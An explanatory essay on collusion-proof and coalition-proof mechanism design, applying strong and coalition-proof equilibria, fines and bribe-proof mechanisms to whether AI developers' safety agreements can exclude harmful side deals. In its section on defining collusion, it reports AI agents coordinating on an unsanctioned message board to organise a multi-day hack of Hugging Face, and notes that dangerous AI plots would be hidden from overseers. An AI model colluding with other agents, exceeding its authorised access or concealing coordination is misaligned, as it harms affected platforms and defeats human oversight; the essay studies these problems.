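# Collusion-proof and coalition-proof mechanism design, and whether a safety agreement can rule out side deals

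## Mechanisms, side contracts and the problem of a safety agreement

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it among people who each pursue their own interest. It covers auctions, voting procedures and tax schedules. Leonid Hurwicz began the field in 1960, and he, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it. The later theory of collusion studies how much such rules can still achieve when some participants can make private deals with one another.

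AI developers now face a version of that problem. Any leading developer could slow down at any time, as Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but competition at home and abroad makes that difficult. The industry's proposals for a slowdown therefore depend on rivals acting together. To do that, developers need a way to enforce their promises to each other, which they can also use to enforce promises that seriously harm everyone else. Can one set of rules secure cooperation on safety and also prevent side deals that harm outsiders?

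### Truth-telling and joining

In Hurwicz's formulation, a mechanism is a system of communication in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. The principal designs the mechanism, and the rule should serve the principal's interest. A participant's type is what it privately knows, such as its costs or how much it values an outcome. To predict what participants will do, theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. Some mechanisms go further and give participants a dominant strategy, which is a participant's best choice whatever the others do.

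A mechanism is incentive-compatible if no participant can gain by lying. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, a bidder has no reason to understate what a painting is worth to her. A mechanism is individually rational if participants expect to be no worse off by joining than by staying out. No owner will join a scheme that may force her to sell her piano for less than she thinks it is worth.

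The two conditions can conflict with efficiency, and the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* gives an example. Erika owns a piano worth *x* to her, and Peter values it at *y*. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. If both were honest, they would trade exactly when *y* exceeds *x*. But Erika does better by naming slightly more than *x*, because she loses only the sales that would have earned her almost nothing and gets a better price on the rest. Peter names a price below *y* for the same reason. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and both use linear bidding rules, the best they can do is trade when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can remove the loss entirely if participation is voluntary.

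Private information also costs the principal money. Suppose a buyer must have a part from a supplier whose cost is either 40 or 60, and only the supplier knows which. To be sure of getting the part, the buyer must offer 60, which gives a low-cost supplier a profit of 20. Economists call that profit an information rent, the gain a participant must receive to reveal its type truthfully.

The revelation principle makes it manageable to search among the endless conceivable mechanisms. For any outcome that a mechanism reaches in equilibrium, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism that reaches the same outcome by only asking participants for their types. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sketches the proof. It starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium in which a participant of type *t* sends the message *m(t)*. A second mechanism asks only for a type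 and, on receiving the report *t′*, carries out whatever *m(t′)* would have led to in the original. If a participant of type *t* could gain by reporting *t′*, she could have gained in the original by sending *m(t′)* instead of *m(t)*, so the original would not have been in equilibrium.

### When participants can sign side contracts

The proof compares what one person gets by changing her own message while everyone else's messages stay the same. It does not cover what two people get by changing their messages together. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, state the underlying assumption that either participants cannot enforce agreements among themselves or the principal can prevent such agreements at no cost. They drop this assumption and let the participants collude.

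Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised a mechanism in the early 1970s that shows how much depends on the assumption. A town is deciding whether to build a bridge. Each resident reports what the bridge is worth to them. The town builds if the reports add up to more than the cost, and each resident then pays the cost minus the total of everyone else's reports. Honesty is a dominant strategy. Suppose the bridge costs 100 and Anna, Ben and Carl each value it at 30. Honest reports total 90, so the town does not build. If Anna alone claims a value of 60, the total rises to 120, the town builds, and she pays 100 − 60 = 40 for something worth 30 to her, a loss of 10.

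Two people can exploit this mechanism by lying together, although no one can exploit it by lying alone. If Anna and Ben both claim 60, the total is 150, and each of them owes 100 − 90 = 10 and comes out 20 ahead. Once Ben is lying, Anna gains nothing from her own lie, but each lie cuts the other liar's bill by 30. Carl, who took no part, owes 100 − 120 = −20, so the town pays him 20. The three bills add up to zero, and the treasury bears the full 100 for a bridge worth 90.

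Anna and Ben have a side contract, a private agreement among some participants on how to behave in the mechanism and what to pay one another. Those who join it form a coalition. An excluded party is anyone the side contract affects who has not joined it, whether or not they take part in the mechanism. The taxpayers who fund the treasury are excluded parties here, and so is Carl, even though he profits.

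How much damage side contracts can do depends on three things that are easy to run together.

- **Can the coalition enforce its deal?** Neither Anna nor Ben gains by going back on theirs, but two shops that agree on a high price each have a reason to undercut the other. Where nothing outside the coalition holds its members to their word, the only deals to worry about are those that would hold by themselves, which is the idea behind coalition-proof equilibrium.
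- **Can its members pay one another?** Without payments, a deal has to leave every member better off as it stands. With them it is enough that the members gain in total, since the winners can compensate the losers.
- **Do they know one another's types?** If Ben cannot tell what a false report would cost Anna, she has reason to exaggerate when she names her price. The coalition then has the principal's own problem on its hands, because its side contract must itself make truth-telling and joining pay. Ignorance inside a coalition can protect the people outside it.

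### What counts as collusion

Lawyers, economists and AI researchers differ on which side contracts count as collusion. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) compares the legal definition with the game-theoretic one. Under American law, collusion requires an agreement. The Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The judge Richard Posner remarked that the Act does not oblige sellers to compete but "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete." In 1946 the courts ruled against the dominant tobacco firms on mostly circumstantial evidence, such as the nearly identical prices that the three largest had charged from 1928 to 1940. More recently, courts have generally wanted evidence of overt communication.

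Game theorists define collusion by what firms do, regardless of how they came to do it. A firm competes if its price maximizes its current profit given what its rivals are doing. Firms collude if they coordinate on an equilibrium that keeps prices above the competitive level through future rewards for firms that hold the price and punishment for those that cut it. Firms that match each other's high prices without communicating therefore collude in this sense, but may well break no law. Neither definition settles whether anyone is worse off. Chassang and Ortner cite models in which a buyer who deals repeatedly with the same group of sellers gets better quality because of such rewards and punishments.

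Some readers think economists misuse the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, complains that an article on trading algorithms uses variants of the word 322 times in 44 pages, while its abstract disclaims any agreement, communication or intent. Brown takes collusion to mean a secret agreement, with a hint of wrongdoing.

The dispute has a practical side in AI research. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adopts a classification in which *collusion* is one of the core ways multi-agent systems fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict. Some sceptics in AI safety hold that collusion is just cooperation the speaker dislikes, so there is nothing distinct to detect or train away. The usual reply is that collusion, as the dictionary defines it, involves secrecy. Agents are colluding if they want to keep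 their arrangement hidden, whereas agents working together on a large programming task would readily tell an outsider what they are doing.

But secrecy fits the ordinary use of the word "collusion" badly. Friends who secretly plan a surprise party are not colluding, unless perhaps the guest of honour would not want one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an unsanctioned message board on which OpenAI's agents organised a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to escape human notice, yet plenty of people called it collusion. The secrecy test may still serve as a rule of thumb for AI agents, because while people have the power to stop an agent they catch, the most dangerous plots would have to be hidden.

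*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion by the harm it causes. The definition does not require secrecy because, as Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, the victim suffers the same loss whether or not the collusion is secret. The definition compares two ways of playing a game that has at least two colluders and at least one victim. The second way is weakly collusive relative to the first if every colluder does better under it and every victim does worse. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both ways of playing are Nash equilibria.

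This definition is precise, and it makes clear that the verdict depends on a baseline for comparison and a list of victims. Both choices matter because acceptable cooperation can also leave someone worse off. Two friends who improve a business plan together harm their competitors, and nobody objects. A thief is worse off when a watchman cooperates with the police by reporting him. Rose and colleagues object instead that AI agents may have no coherent preferences by which to judge whether they are better or worse off. Their own working definition requires that the agents communicate and then take actions that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, classes as harmful. This is useful for building detectors, but it leaves that party to decide what counts as harm.

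Other definitions of collusion refer to set rules. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because of its interactions with other agents. This definition doesn't mention secrecy or victims. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) combines all the tests, defining collusion as agents secretly coordinating, departing from the rules the system's designer intended, and benefiting at the expense of others. Departure from the rules is the easiest of these to check, but how well it indicates harm depends on how good the rules are.

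In September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development and put safety ahead of growth (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Little more than a week later, an antitrust suit alleged that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI down, possibly harming paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The harm test for collusion can give opposite verdicts on this slowdown, depending on whose harm counts and what the slowdown is compared with. If the test considers harm to subscribers and the baseline is unrestrained rivalry, a slowdown that suits the companies could count as collusion. The same slowdown would not count if the test considers harm to the general public and the baseline is a race that endangers them.

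"Side contract" is the better term for analysis because it is neutral. It covers a pact to test more carefully as well as a pact to stop testing, and it doesn't imply who gains or loses from either.

### Two developers and a public

Existing safety agreements are loose. For example, the White House accord that six American AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The case below is simpler, to make the logic easier to follow. It is invented, and its numbers are not estimates.

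Two developers each choose one of three actions: hold a release until it passes its safety tests (C), race (R), or quietly drop the tests (H). H benefits a developer only if both choose it. Each cell lists the payoffs to the row developer, the column developer and the public, in that order. The public makes no choice.

| | C (hold) | R (race) | H (drop tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C (hold)** | 3, 3; public 0 | 0, 4; public −6 | 2, 0; public −6 |
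| **R (race)** | 4, 0; public −6 | 1, 1; public −6 | 6, 0; public −6 |
| **H (drop tests)** | 0, 2; public −6 | 0, 6; public −6 | 5, 5; public −10 |

Racing is the dominant strategy for the row developer. If its rival holds, racing brings it 4, compared with 3 for holding and 0 for dropping the tests. If the rival races, racing brings 1 and anything else brings 0. If the rival drops the tests, racing brings 6, compared with 5 for also dropping them and 2 for holding. The game is symmetric, so racing is also dominant for the column developer. If the two act separately, they end at (R,R), where each gets 1 and the public loses 6.

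This looks like a familiar trap, and the familiar solution is a binding contract between the developers. Both prefer (C,C), where each gets 3, to the race, and the public would lose nothing. Without a contract, neither will hold back, because a developer that defects while the other holds back gets 4. Any penalty above 1 for breach is enough to make them both comply.

However, the same penalty supports (H,H) equally well, because there too a developer gains exactly 1 by breaking the deal, getting 6 instead of 5. Developers who can bind themselves can therefore choose either deal, and they will choose (H,H), dropping the tests, because it pays each of them 5. Payments between them don't change this choice, since (H,H) gives the pair 10 in total and no other cell gives them more than 6. The public ends up with −10, which is 4 worse than its loss of 6 from the race, even though the power to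 bind could have spared it that loss entirely.

Under the test of Foxabbott and colleagues, with the public as victim, (H,H) is weakly collusive relative to both the race and (C,C), while (C,C) is not collusive relative to the race. (H,H) is not strongly collusive because it is not a Nash equilibrium and so needs enforcement. Adding up everyone's payoffs reveals only part of the problem. The totals are 6 for (C,C), 0 for (H,H) and −4 for the race, so this measure ranks the harmful deal below (C,C) but above having no deal, even though the deal leaves the public worse off.

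The developers would reverse their ranking of the two deals if each had to pay a fine equal to the public's loss, but somebody would have to be able to measure the loss and be willing to collect the fine. Better tools for reaching and keeping agreements do not help by themselves, and Forethought, a research organisation, has asked whether such tools favour healthy cooperation or collusion. A safety agreement needs a mechanism under which the developers can commit to (C,C) but not to (H,H).

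## Agreements that must enforce themselves: strong and coalition-proof equilibrium

In the developers' game, the power to sign binding contracts leads the pair to drop their safety tests. Suppose instead that they can talk freely, but no court or other third party will penalise a developer that breaks its word. Each will then keep only the promises that it still wants to keep when the time comes to act. Game theorists have two main ways of describing what happens in this situation. A strong equilibrium is tested against every joint plan that a group could make, while a coalition-proof equilibrium is tested only against plans that the group's members would actually carry out.

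### Strong equilibrium

Robert Aumann introduced strong Nash equilibrium in 1959, extending the Nash condition from individuals to groups. In a strong equilibrium, no coalition of any size can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together while everyone else's strategies stay the same. A single player counts as a coalition of one, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

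Strong equilibrium is very demanding because the whole set of players also counts as a coalition. An outcome qualifies only if no individual has a reason to defect and there is no other outcome that everyone would prefer. No outcome in the developers' game meets both conditions. Racing is dominant, so the only Nash equilibrium is (R,R), which gives each developer a payoff of 1. But (R,R) fails the second condition, because the two developers could move together to (C,C) for 3 each, or to (H,H) for 5 each.

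A plan to play (H,H) does not threaten (R,R). If the developers meet and agree to drop their tests, each still does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do, so both race. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, consider strong equilibrium too strict because it can rule out an agreement on the basis of deviations like this one, which are not themselves self-enforcing.

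### Coalition-proof equilibrium

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) defines coalition-proof Nash equilibrium for settings where players can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Under this definition, a joint deviation matters only if it is self-enforcing, which means that no smaller group among the deviators would go on to desert it. The desertion has to pass the same test. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl plan to deviate together, but Anna and Ben could do better by deserting Carl. That rules out the plan, unless Anna or Ben would then desert the other, in which case their desertion of Carl is not self-enforcing either. The checking always ends, because each group of deserters is smaller than the last and a single player has nobody left to desert.

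The formal definition builds up from small games to large ones. If everyone outside a coalition keeps to their strategies, its members face a smaller game among themselves.

1. In a game with one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if no other strategy gives that player more.
2. In a game with two players, a pair of strategies is self-enforcing if each player is doing the best they can given what the other does. This is just Nash equilibrium. The pair is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other Nash equilibrium gives both players more.
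3. In a game with *n* players, take the definition as settled for all smaller games. A set of strategies is self-enforcing if, for every coalition short of the whole group, the members' strategies are coalition-proof in the smaller game they face. It is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing set of strategies gives every player more.

With three players, for example, each pair must be playing a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game that results when the third player's strategy is held fixed, and that game must have no other Nash equilibrium that both prefer. Moreno and Wooders prove that the definition is equivalent to requiring that no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off. Every strong equilibrium meets this requirement, and every strategy profile that meets it is a Nash equilibrium.

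The developers' game has only one Nash equilibrium, (R,R), so that equilibrium is coalition-proof. Without enforcement, the developers can sustain neither (H,H), which would harm the public more, nor (C,C), which would be safe.

Outsiders cannot always rely on this protection. In the town's bridge scheme, Anna and Ben gained at the treasury's expense by lying together. Once both are lying, neither can do better by changing their own report, so their plan is self-enforcing. Honesty is therefore not coalition-proof in that mechanism, even though it is a dominant strategy.

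### Fines that stop one developer but not two

Now let a principal fine each developer 1.5 at every outcome except (C,C). After fines, the developers' payoffs are:

| | C (hold) | R (race) | H (drop tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C (hold)** | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 | 0.5, −1.5 |
| **R (race)** | 2.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | 4.5, −1.5 |
| **H (drop tests)** | −1.5, 0.5 | −1.5, 4.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |

A developer whose rival holds now gets 3 by holding and 2.5 by racing, so (C,C) is a Nash equilibrium. (R,R) is still an equilibrium, and in a third, each developer holds with probability 2/3, races otherwise, and gets 1.5 on average. Both developers prefer (C,C) to the other two, so it is the only coalition-proof equilibrium. They need to talk to reach it, but they don't need a contract.

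(C,C) is not a strong equilibrium, because the pair could agree to drop the tests, move to (H,H) and get 3.5 each. That plan is not self-enforcing, because either developer could then get 4.5 by racing. (C,C) therefore survives it unless the pair can enforce a side contract. As in the game without fines, any private penalty above 1 would enforce the deal. Both developers would then stop testing, and the principal would collect 3 in fines.

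A larger fine removes this weakness. Any fine above 1 stops a developer from racing while its rival holds, but the fine must be at least 2 to make the joint move to (H,H) unprofitable as well, since 5 − 2 = 3. With a fine of 2 or more, (C,C) is a strong equilibrium even if the developers can pay each other, because no other cell gives the pair more than 6 in total. A principal who sets the fine between 1 and 2 relies on the developers' inability to trust each other. Whatever the fine, the principal must also be able to tell (H,H) from (C,C), which may be hard when the developers drop their tests quietly.

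Repeated dealings can create trust without a court. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, model how promises and punishments in later rounds can deter coalitions from breaking an arrangement. Punishing one member can be enough, because a joint deviation needs the consent of all its members. In a perfect coalitional equilibrium, which *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium* (2026) analyses, play after a group deviation can switch to the path that is worst for one of the deviators, who is chosen so that they would not have gained by taking part.

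Repetition also supports harmful deals. Suppose the developers play the game without fines every year, and both race forever once either breaks a deal. A developer that breaks either deal gains 1 in the first year. In each later year it loses 2 if the deal was (C,C) and 4 if the deal was (H,H). The developers can sustain (C,C) if each values next year's payoff at a third or more of this year's. For (H,H) a fifth is enough, because they have more to lose if the deal collapses.

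### Correlated play

Some games have no equilibrium of either kind, which is the usual objection to both definitions. Moreno and Wooders give an example in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choices match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two.

In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails. Players 1 and 2 can upset it by switching to tails together. The mirror-image equilibrium fails in the same way. In the only other Nash equilibrium, each player tosses a coin. All three then match a quarter of the time, and players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. If players 1 and 2 both choose heads instead, they match player 3 half the time and break even. Neither can then improve further, so this deviation is self-enforcing too, and the game has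 no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium.

Yet players 1 and 2 can make an obvious agreement to toss one coin between them and both choose the side it shows, while player 3 tosses a separate coin. No player or group of players can improve on this arrangement. The 1987 definition excludes it because it assumes that players randomise independently. Moreno and Wooders therefore allow correlated strategies, in which players' choices may depend on a shared signal, and this arrangement becomes the game's only coalition-proof equilibrium.

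Correlation can also destroy an equilibrium. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. A firm that enters alone gets 1 and its rival gets −1. If both enter, each gets −2, and if neither does, each gets 0. In one coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 1/2 and gets an average payoff of −1/2. Now suppose the firms first announce their intentions, each saying "enter" with probability 3/4. If the announcements differ, the firms act on them. If they match, each firm enters with probability 1/2 as before. This raises the average payoff to −5/16, so the announcements upset the original equilibrium even though they are not binding.

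The answer also depends on when players can talk. Moreno and Wooders have players plan their deviations before a mediator privately tells each of them what to do. An earlier definition by Einy and Peleg lets them plan only afterwards. In one version of the game of Chicken, a plan worth 5 to each player fails Moreno and Wooders's test, because the players could agree beforehand on another self-enforcing plan worth 5.25. The same plan passes Einy and Peleg's test, because a player told to take the aggressive action expects 7, the highest payoff in the game, and will not agree to any change.

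With private information, one member of a coalition can lie while another disobeys. Moreno and Wooders change the coin game so that player 1's side of the coin is a type, known only to player 1, who reports it to a mediator. The mediator then tells players 2 and 3 what to choose so that player 3 never matches. Players 1 and 2 still lose if only one of them deviates, but they win every time if player 1 lies and player 2 disobeys.

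(C,C) is still coalition-proof in the game with fines of 1.5. Moreno and Wooders prove that an outcome is coalition-proof, with or without correlation, if it uses only actions that survive the repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones and gives every player at least as much as any other outcome built from those actions. Racing always gives a higher payoff than H, so H is deleted. Of the four remaining outcomes, (C,C) is the best for both developers.

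### When no agreement is stable

Letting players correlate their strategies does not guarantee that a coalition-proof equilibrium exists. Moreno and Wooders analyse another three-player game in which whichever player has the lowest payoff can always find a partner for a self-enforcing deviation. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) gives a further example, and Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, prove that existence can still fail under a looser form of correlated equilibrium. They also note that deciding whether a symmetric two-player game has a strong equilibrium is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the games grow.

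Non-existence could be a sign that the players would never settle on anything. Ambrus (2006), in *Coalitional Rationalizability*, however, argues that a concept which fails in a natural class of games is suspect even where it does give an answer. In his alternative, a group of players agrees only to avoid certain strategies, rather than to play exact ones. They do so when every member expects a higher payoff from keeping to the restriction than from any strategy it excludes. Repeating this step always leaves each player at least one strategy.

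His example has three players who vote secretly on how to divide a dollar. An allocation wins if at least two vote for it. If all three vote for allocations that give everyone at least a quarter, each player also receives 100 dollars from outside. The game has no coalition-proof equilibrium, because any two players can always agree to split the quarter left over once everyone has one. Ambrus's procedure still predicts, reasonably, that all three will vote for allocations that give everyone at least a quarter, and it leaves the rest open. In the developers' game with fines of 1.5, it selects (C,C), as coalition-proofness does.

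Liu and colleagues relax the equilibrium requirement. For each plan of play, they find the largest gain per member that any coalition could get by deviating, and they choose the plan that makes this gain as small as possible. Such a plan always exists, but a coalition may still have good reason to deviate from it. The size of the remaining gain indicates how much outside enforcement the plan would need.

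### Who may deviate and how outsiders respond

Coalition-proof equilibrium also restricts further deviations to subsets of the group that deviated first. Suppose developers 1 and 2 plan to break a three-way agreement. The definition requires that neither would then desert the other alone, but it does not rule out developer 2 leaving to team up with developer 3. A deviation can therefore count as credible even when one of its members has a better offer from outside. Ambrus calls such restrictions "debatable". Ray and Vohra (1997) adopt the same restriction in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* and concede that removing it is "far from trivial".

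Ray and Vohra disagree with Bernheim and colleagues mainly about how outsiders respond when a coalition deviates. Coalition-proofness assumes that outsiders carry on as before, which makes sense if the coalition acts in secret and nobody's promises bind. Where agreements do bind, a coalition deviates by walking out of the negotiations, and the others will respond. Ray and Vohra therefore have each coalition look ahead to the new equilibrium its departure would cause, including any further break-ups. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, the coalition-proof outcome is defection, while the binding agreement is cooperation.

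In the developers' game, a developer that walks out can expect the race and a payoff of 1. If the developers choose among the nine cells, (H,H) is the only agreement that survives, even with fines of 1.5.

Economists commonly assume that people who can make binding agreements, and who know everything relevant about each other, will exploit every gain from cooperation. Ray and Vohra show that this can fail with three or more players. In their example, each player gets 2.6 if all act alone. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the one who left gets 3.7 and the other two get 2.7 each. No agreement among all three gives each of them 3.7, so somebody always gains by leaving. The other two stay together because 2.7 is more than 2.6, even though all three could do better together. The same thing happens with public goods, where some people leave the group that pays and enjoy what it provides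 for free.

An agreement among many developers or states could unravel this way. A holdout would benefit from the others' restraint and could count on it continuing, because the others would still prefer restraint among themselves to none. This problem would remain even with perfect enforcement and no secrets.

### What a principal can achieve

So far the rules of the game have been fixed, apart from the fines. A principal who designs the whole mechanism wants every equilibrium to lead to an acceptable outcome. Which outcomes are acceptable usually depends on the participants' preferences, which the principal does not know. A social choice rule lists the acceptable outcomes for each combination of preferences. A mechanism implements the rule if, for each combination, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the ones the rule lists.

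Coalitions can help the principal. Maskin's *Implementation and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (1978) gives an example in which two people keep an existing arrangement unless both vote to replace it. Suppose both want the replacement. Both voting against it is still a Nash equilibrium, since neither can change the result alone, but it is not a strong equilibrium, because together they can. The mechanism therefore implements the intended rule if the two can coordinate, but not if they act separately. Guo and Yannelis (2022) showed that a principal who knows which coalitions can form may be able to implement rules that could not be implemented if everyone acted alone. A principal who has to allow for every possible coalition faces much stricter conditions.

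Maskin's general results are mostly negative. They concern rules with *no veto power*, under which an outcome is acceptable whenever everyone, or all but one person, ranks it first. A mechanism can implement such a rule in Nash equilibrium if the rule is also monotonic, meaning that an acceptable outcome stays acceptable as long as it does not fall in anyone's ranking relative to any alternative. But no mechanism can implement a rule with no veto power in strong equilibrium when there are three or more alternatives and people may have any preferences.

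The proof for three people is short. Let Anna, Ben and Carl choose a colour, with these preferences:

- Anna prefers red to green and green to blue.
- Ben prefers blue to red and red to green.
- Carl prefers green to blue and blue to red.

Suppose some mechanism implements the rule and green is a strong equilibrium outcome. Anna and Ben both prefer red to green. Since they cannot profitably deviate, Carl must be sending a message that blocks red whatever they do. Now change the preferences so that Anna and Ben rank red first and Carl ranks it last. With no veto power, red is acceptable, so it must be a strong equilibrium outcome. But Carl can still send the message that blocks red, and he prefers any other outcome, so he would deviate, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if we start with red or blue instead of green.

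The problem can disappear when there are only two alternatives, and Maskin gives a mechanism that implements majority rule among three people. In *Implementation under strong equilibrium. A complete characterization*, Dutta and Sen later worked out exactly which rules can be implemented. Such characterisations are hard to apply. In *A simple sufficient condition for strong implementation*, Korpela (2013) offered an easier test that is sufficient but not necessary.

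Stronger guarantees are possible in special settings. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports a result by Goubko on a class of mechanisms in which participants bid for shares of a resource and higher bids get higher priority. If participants can transfer neither the resource nor money to one another, every ordinary Nash equilibrium is also strong, so the principal needs no additional protection against coalitions. This condition is hard to meet for AI developers, who can easily pay each other.

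Some principals want to give each participant a veto, so that nobody ends up worse off than under the status quo. Maskin proves that strong equilibrium can then implement exactly one rule, which accepts every outcome that nobody ranks below the status quo and that the participants could not all improve on. To implement it, the principal asks everyone to name an outcome, carries it out if all name the same one, and otherwise keeps the status quo.

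### People who do not play

All these definitions depend only on the players' payoffs. Ray and Vohra apply their theory to firms that sell the same product, and find that with five to eight firms the outcome must be inefficient, by which they mean that the firms together earn less than they could. This would presumably benefit the buyers, but they are not players, so their gains are not counted.

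In the developers' game without fines, the method of Liu and colleagues can select a plan in which both developers follow a shared signal, dropping their tests 80% of the time and racing the other 20%. No coalition can gain more than 0.8 per member by deviating from this plan, compared with 2 at (C,C) and 4 at (R,R). The plan is as stable as any available, but the public loses an average of 9.2 under it.

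The outcome of Maskin's veto mechanism depends on who takes part. Suppose the possible outcomes are the nine cells of the original payoff table, the race is the status quo, and the principal can carry out whichever cell the participants name. If only the developers take part, the mechanism leads to (H,H). If a representative of the public must also agree, the representative rejects (H,H), because it gives the public −10, compared with −6 in the race, and only (C,C) is left. But the developers together would gain 4 from moving to (H,H), and they could offer the representative part of that gain to agree.

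## Rules under which no bribe pays

Most mechanisms that act on what participants report are vulnerable to bribes like the one that could undo Maskin's veto mechanism. Economists have therefore looked for mechanisms under which no bribe can benefit both the payer and the recipient. In most settings, the only ones they have found fix the decision, or at least the prices, before anyone reports.

### The pivot mechanism

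Clarke's pivot mechanism resembles the town's bridge scheme. Each participant reports what a project is worth to it, using a negative number for a loss, and the project goes ahead if the reports total zero or more. A participant is pivotal if the decision would have been different without its report. A pivotal participant pays an amount equal to the loss its report causes the others, and everyone else pays nothing. Reporting honestly is again a dominant strategy.

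Suppose two developers would each gain 10 from a release and the public would lose 50. A representative reports on the public's behalf.

| Reports (developer 1, developer 2, public) | Total | Decision | Payments, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, −50 | −30 | block | 0, 0, 20 |
| 100, 10, −50 | 60 | release | 40, 0, 0 |
| 100, 100, −50 | 150 | release | 0, 0, 0 |

Honest reports block the release. The public is pivotal because the developers' reports alone total 20, so the public pays 20. If one developer claims 100, the release goes ahead, but that developer pays 40 for a release worth 10 to it. If both claim 100, neither is pivotal, because the remaining reports still total 50 when either developer's report is removed. Each developer gains 10 and pays nothing, while the public loses 50.

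The public cannot gain by exaggerating its loss in response. To block the release, its representative would have to report a loss of more than 200, and the public would then owe 200 to avoid a loss of 50. The developers do run a risk if they misjudge the public's loss. If it were 150, their lies would still force the release, but each developer would be pivotal and owe 50.

Other payment formulas do not solve the problem. Green and Laffont (1979) prove in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* that if a mechanism always takes the efficient decision and makes honesty a dominant strategy for individuals, it cannot also make honesty a dominant strategy for coalitions of any given size, from two up. This holds even if the principal is worried only about coalitions of five, for example.

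The reason is easiest to see with two colluders, Anna and Ben. Every mechanism in this class pays each participant the sum of the others' reports if the project goes ahead, plus an extra term that can depend on the others' reports but not on the participant's own. When the project goes ahead, the sum paid to Anna rises one for one with Ben's report, so her extra term would have to fall by the same amount to stop the pair from exaggerating. When the project is blocked, her extra term must not vary with Ben's report, or the pair could profit by changing his report. But the same report from Ben can lead to either decision, depending on Anna's report. Since her extra term cannot depend on her own report, it would have to both fall and stay constant as Ben's report rises, which is impossible.

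A principal who knows exactly who is colluding can treat each coalition as one participant. The two developers would then owe 50 for a release worth 20 to them together. A large population also helps. Green and Laffont assume that people's values follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and consider coalitions smaller than the sixth root of the population, which is 10 for a population of a million. As the population grows, it becomes very unlikely that any such coalition could gain more than a trivial amount per member. This is reassuring for a national referendum on a park, but much less so for an agreement among a handful of AI developers with a great deal at stake.

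### Joint lies and bribes

A mechanism is group strategy-proof, or coalitionally strategy-proof, if no coalition can benefit all its members by misreporting together. A stricter version also rules out joint lies that benefit some members and hurt none. Both versions assume that members do not pay one another.

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, adds payments but considers only the simplest side deal, in which one participant reports honestly and pays another to lie. A mechanism is bribe-proof if no such payment can leave both better off and nobody can gain by lying alone. Schummer does not require efficient decisions or a balanced budget, so the results cover far more mechanisms than Green and Laffont's.

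A mechanism can be group strategy-proof without being bribe-proof. *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) gives an example in which a hundred people can share the $100 cost of a digital good. The mechanism finds the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share, and serves only that group. One person values the good at $0.99, 98 people value it at $1, and the last values it at $100. If everyone is honest, the last person buys the good alone for $100 and gains nothing. If the first person claims a value of $1, all hundred get the good for $1 each. The first person then loses a cent and the last person gains $99. The mechanism is group strategy-proof because a joint lie that helps anyone in the coalition always hurts someone else in it, but a $1 bribe from the last person would more than cover the first person's loss.

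A bribe-proof mechanism can still let two participants profit by lying together. Schummer constructs one in which, for certain types, two participants get 0 each if both are honest and 1 each if both lie. If only one lies, the liar loses 10 and the other gains 2, which is too little to compensate the liar.

### Why bribe-proof mechanisms hardly respond to reports

In Schummer's model, a participant's payoff is the value it puts on the outcome plus the money it receives.

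Suppose Ben might bribe Anna. If she could raise their combined payoff by lying, he could pay her more than she lost and still gain. A bribe-proof mechanism must therefore ensure that Anna's honest report maximises their combined payoff as well as her own.

This leads to Schummer's first theorem, that Ben's payoff must be a continuous function of Anna's report. When Anna's type changes slightly, the best payoff she can reach changes only slightly, and so does the best total the pair can reach through her report. Ben's payoff is that total minus Anna's payoff, so it also changes only slightly. The theorem needs a closed and bounded set of outcomes.

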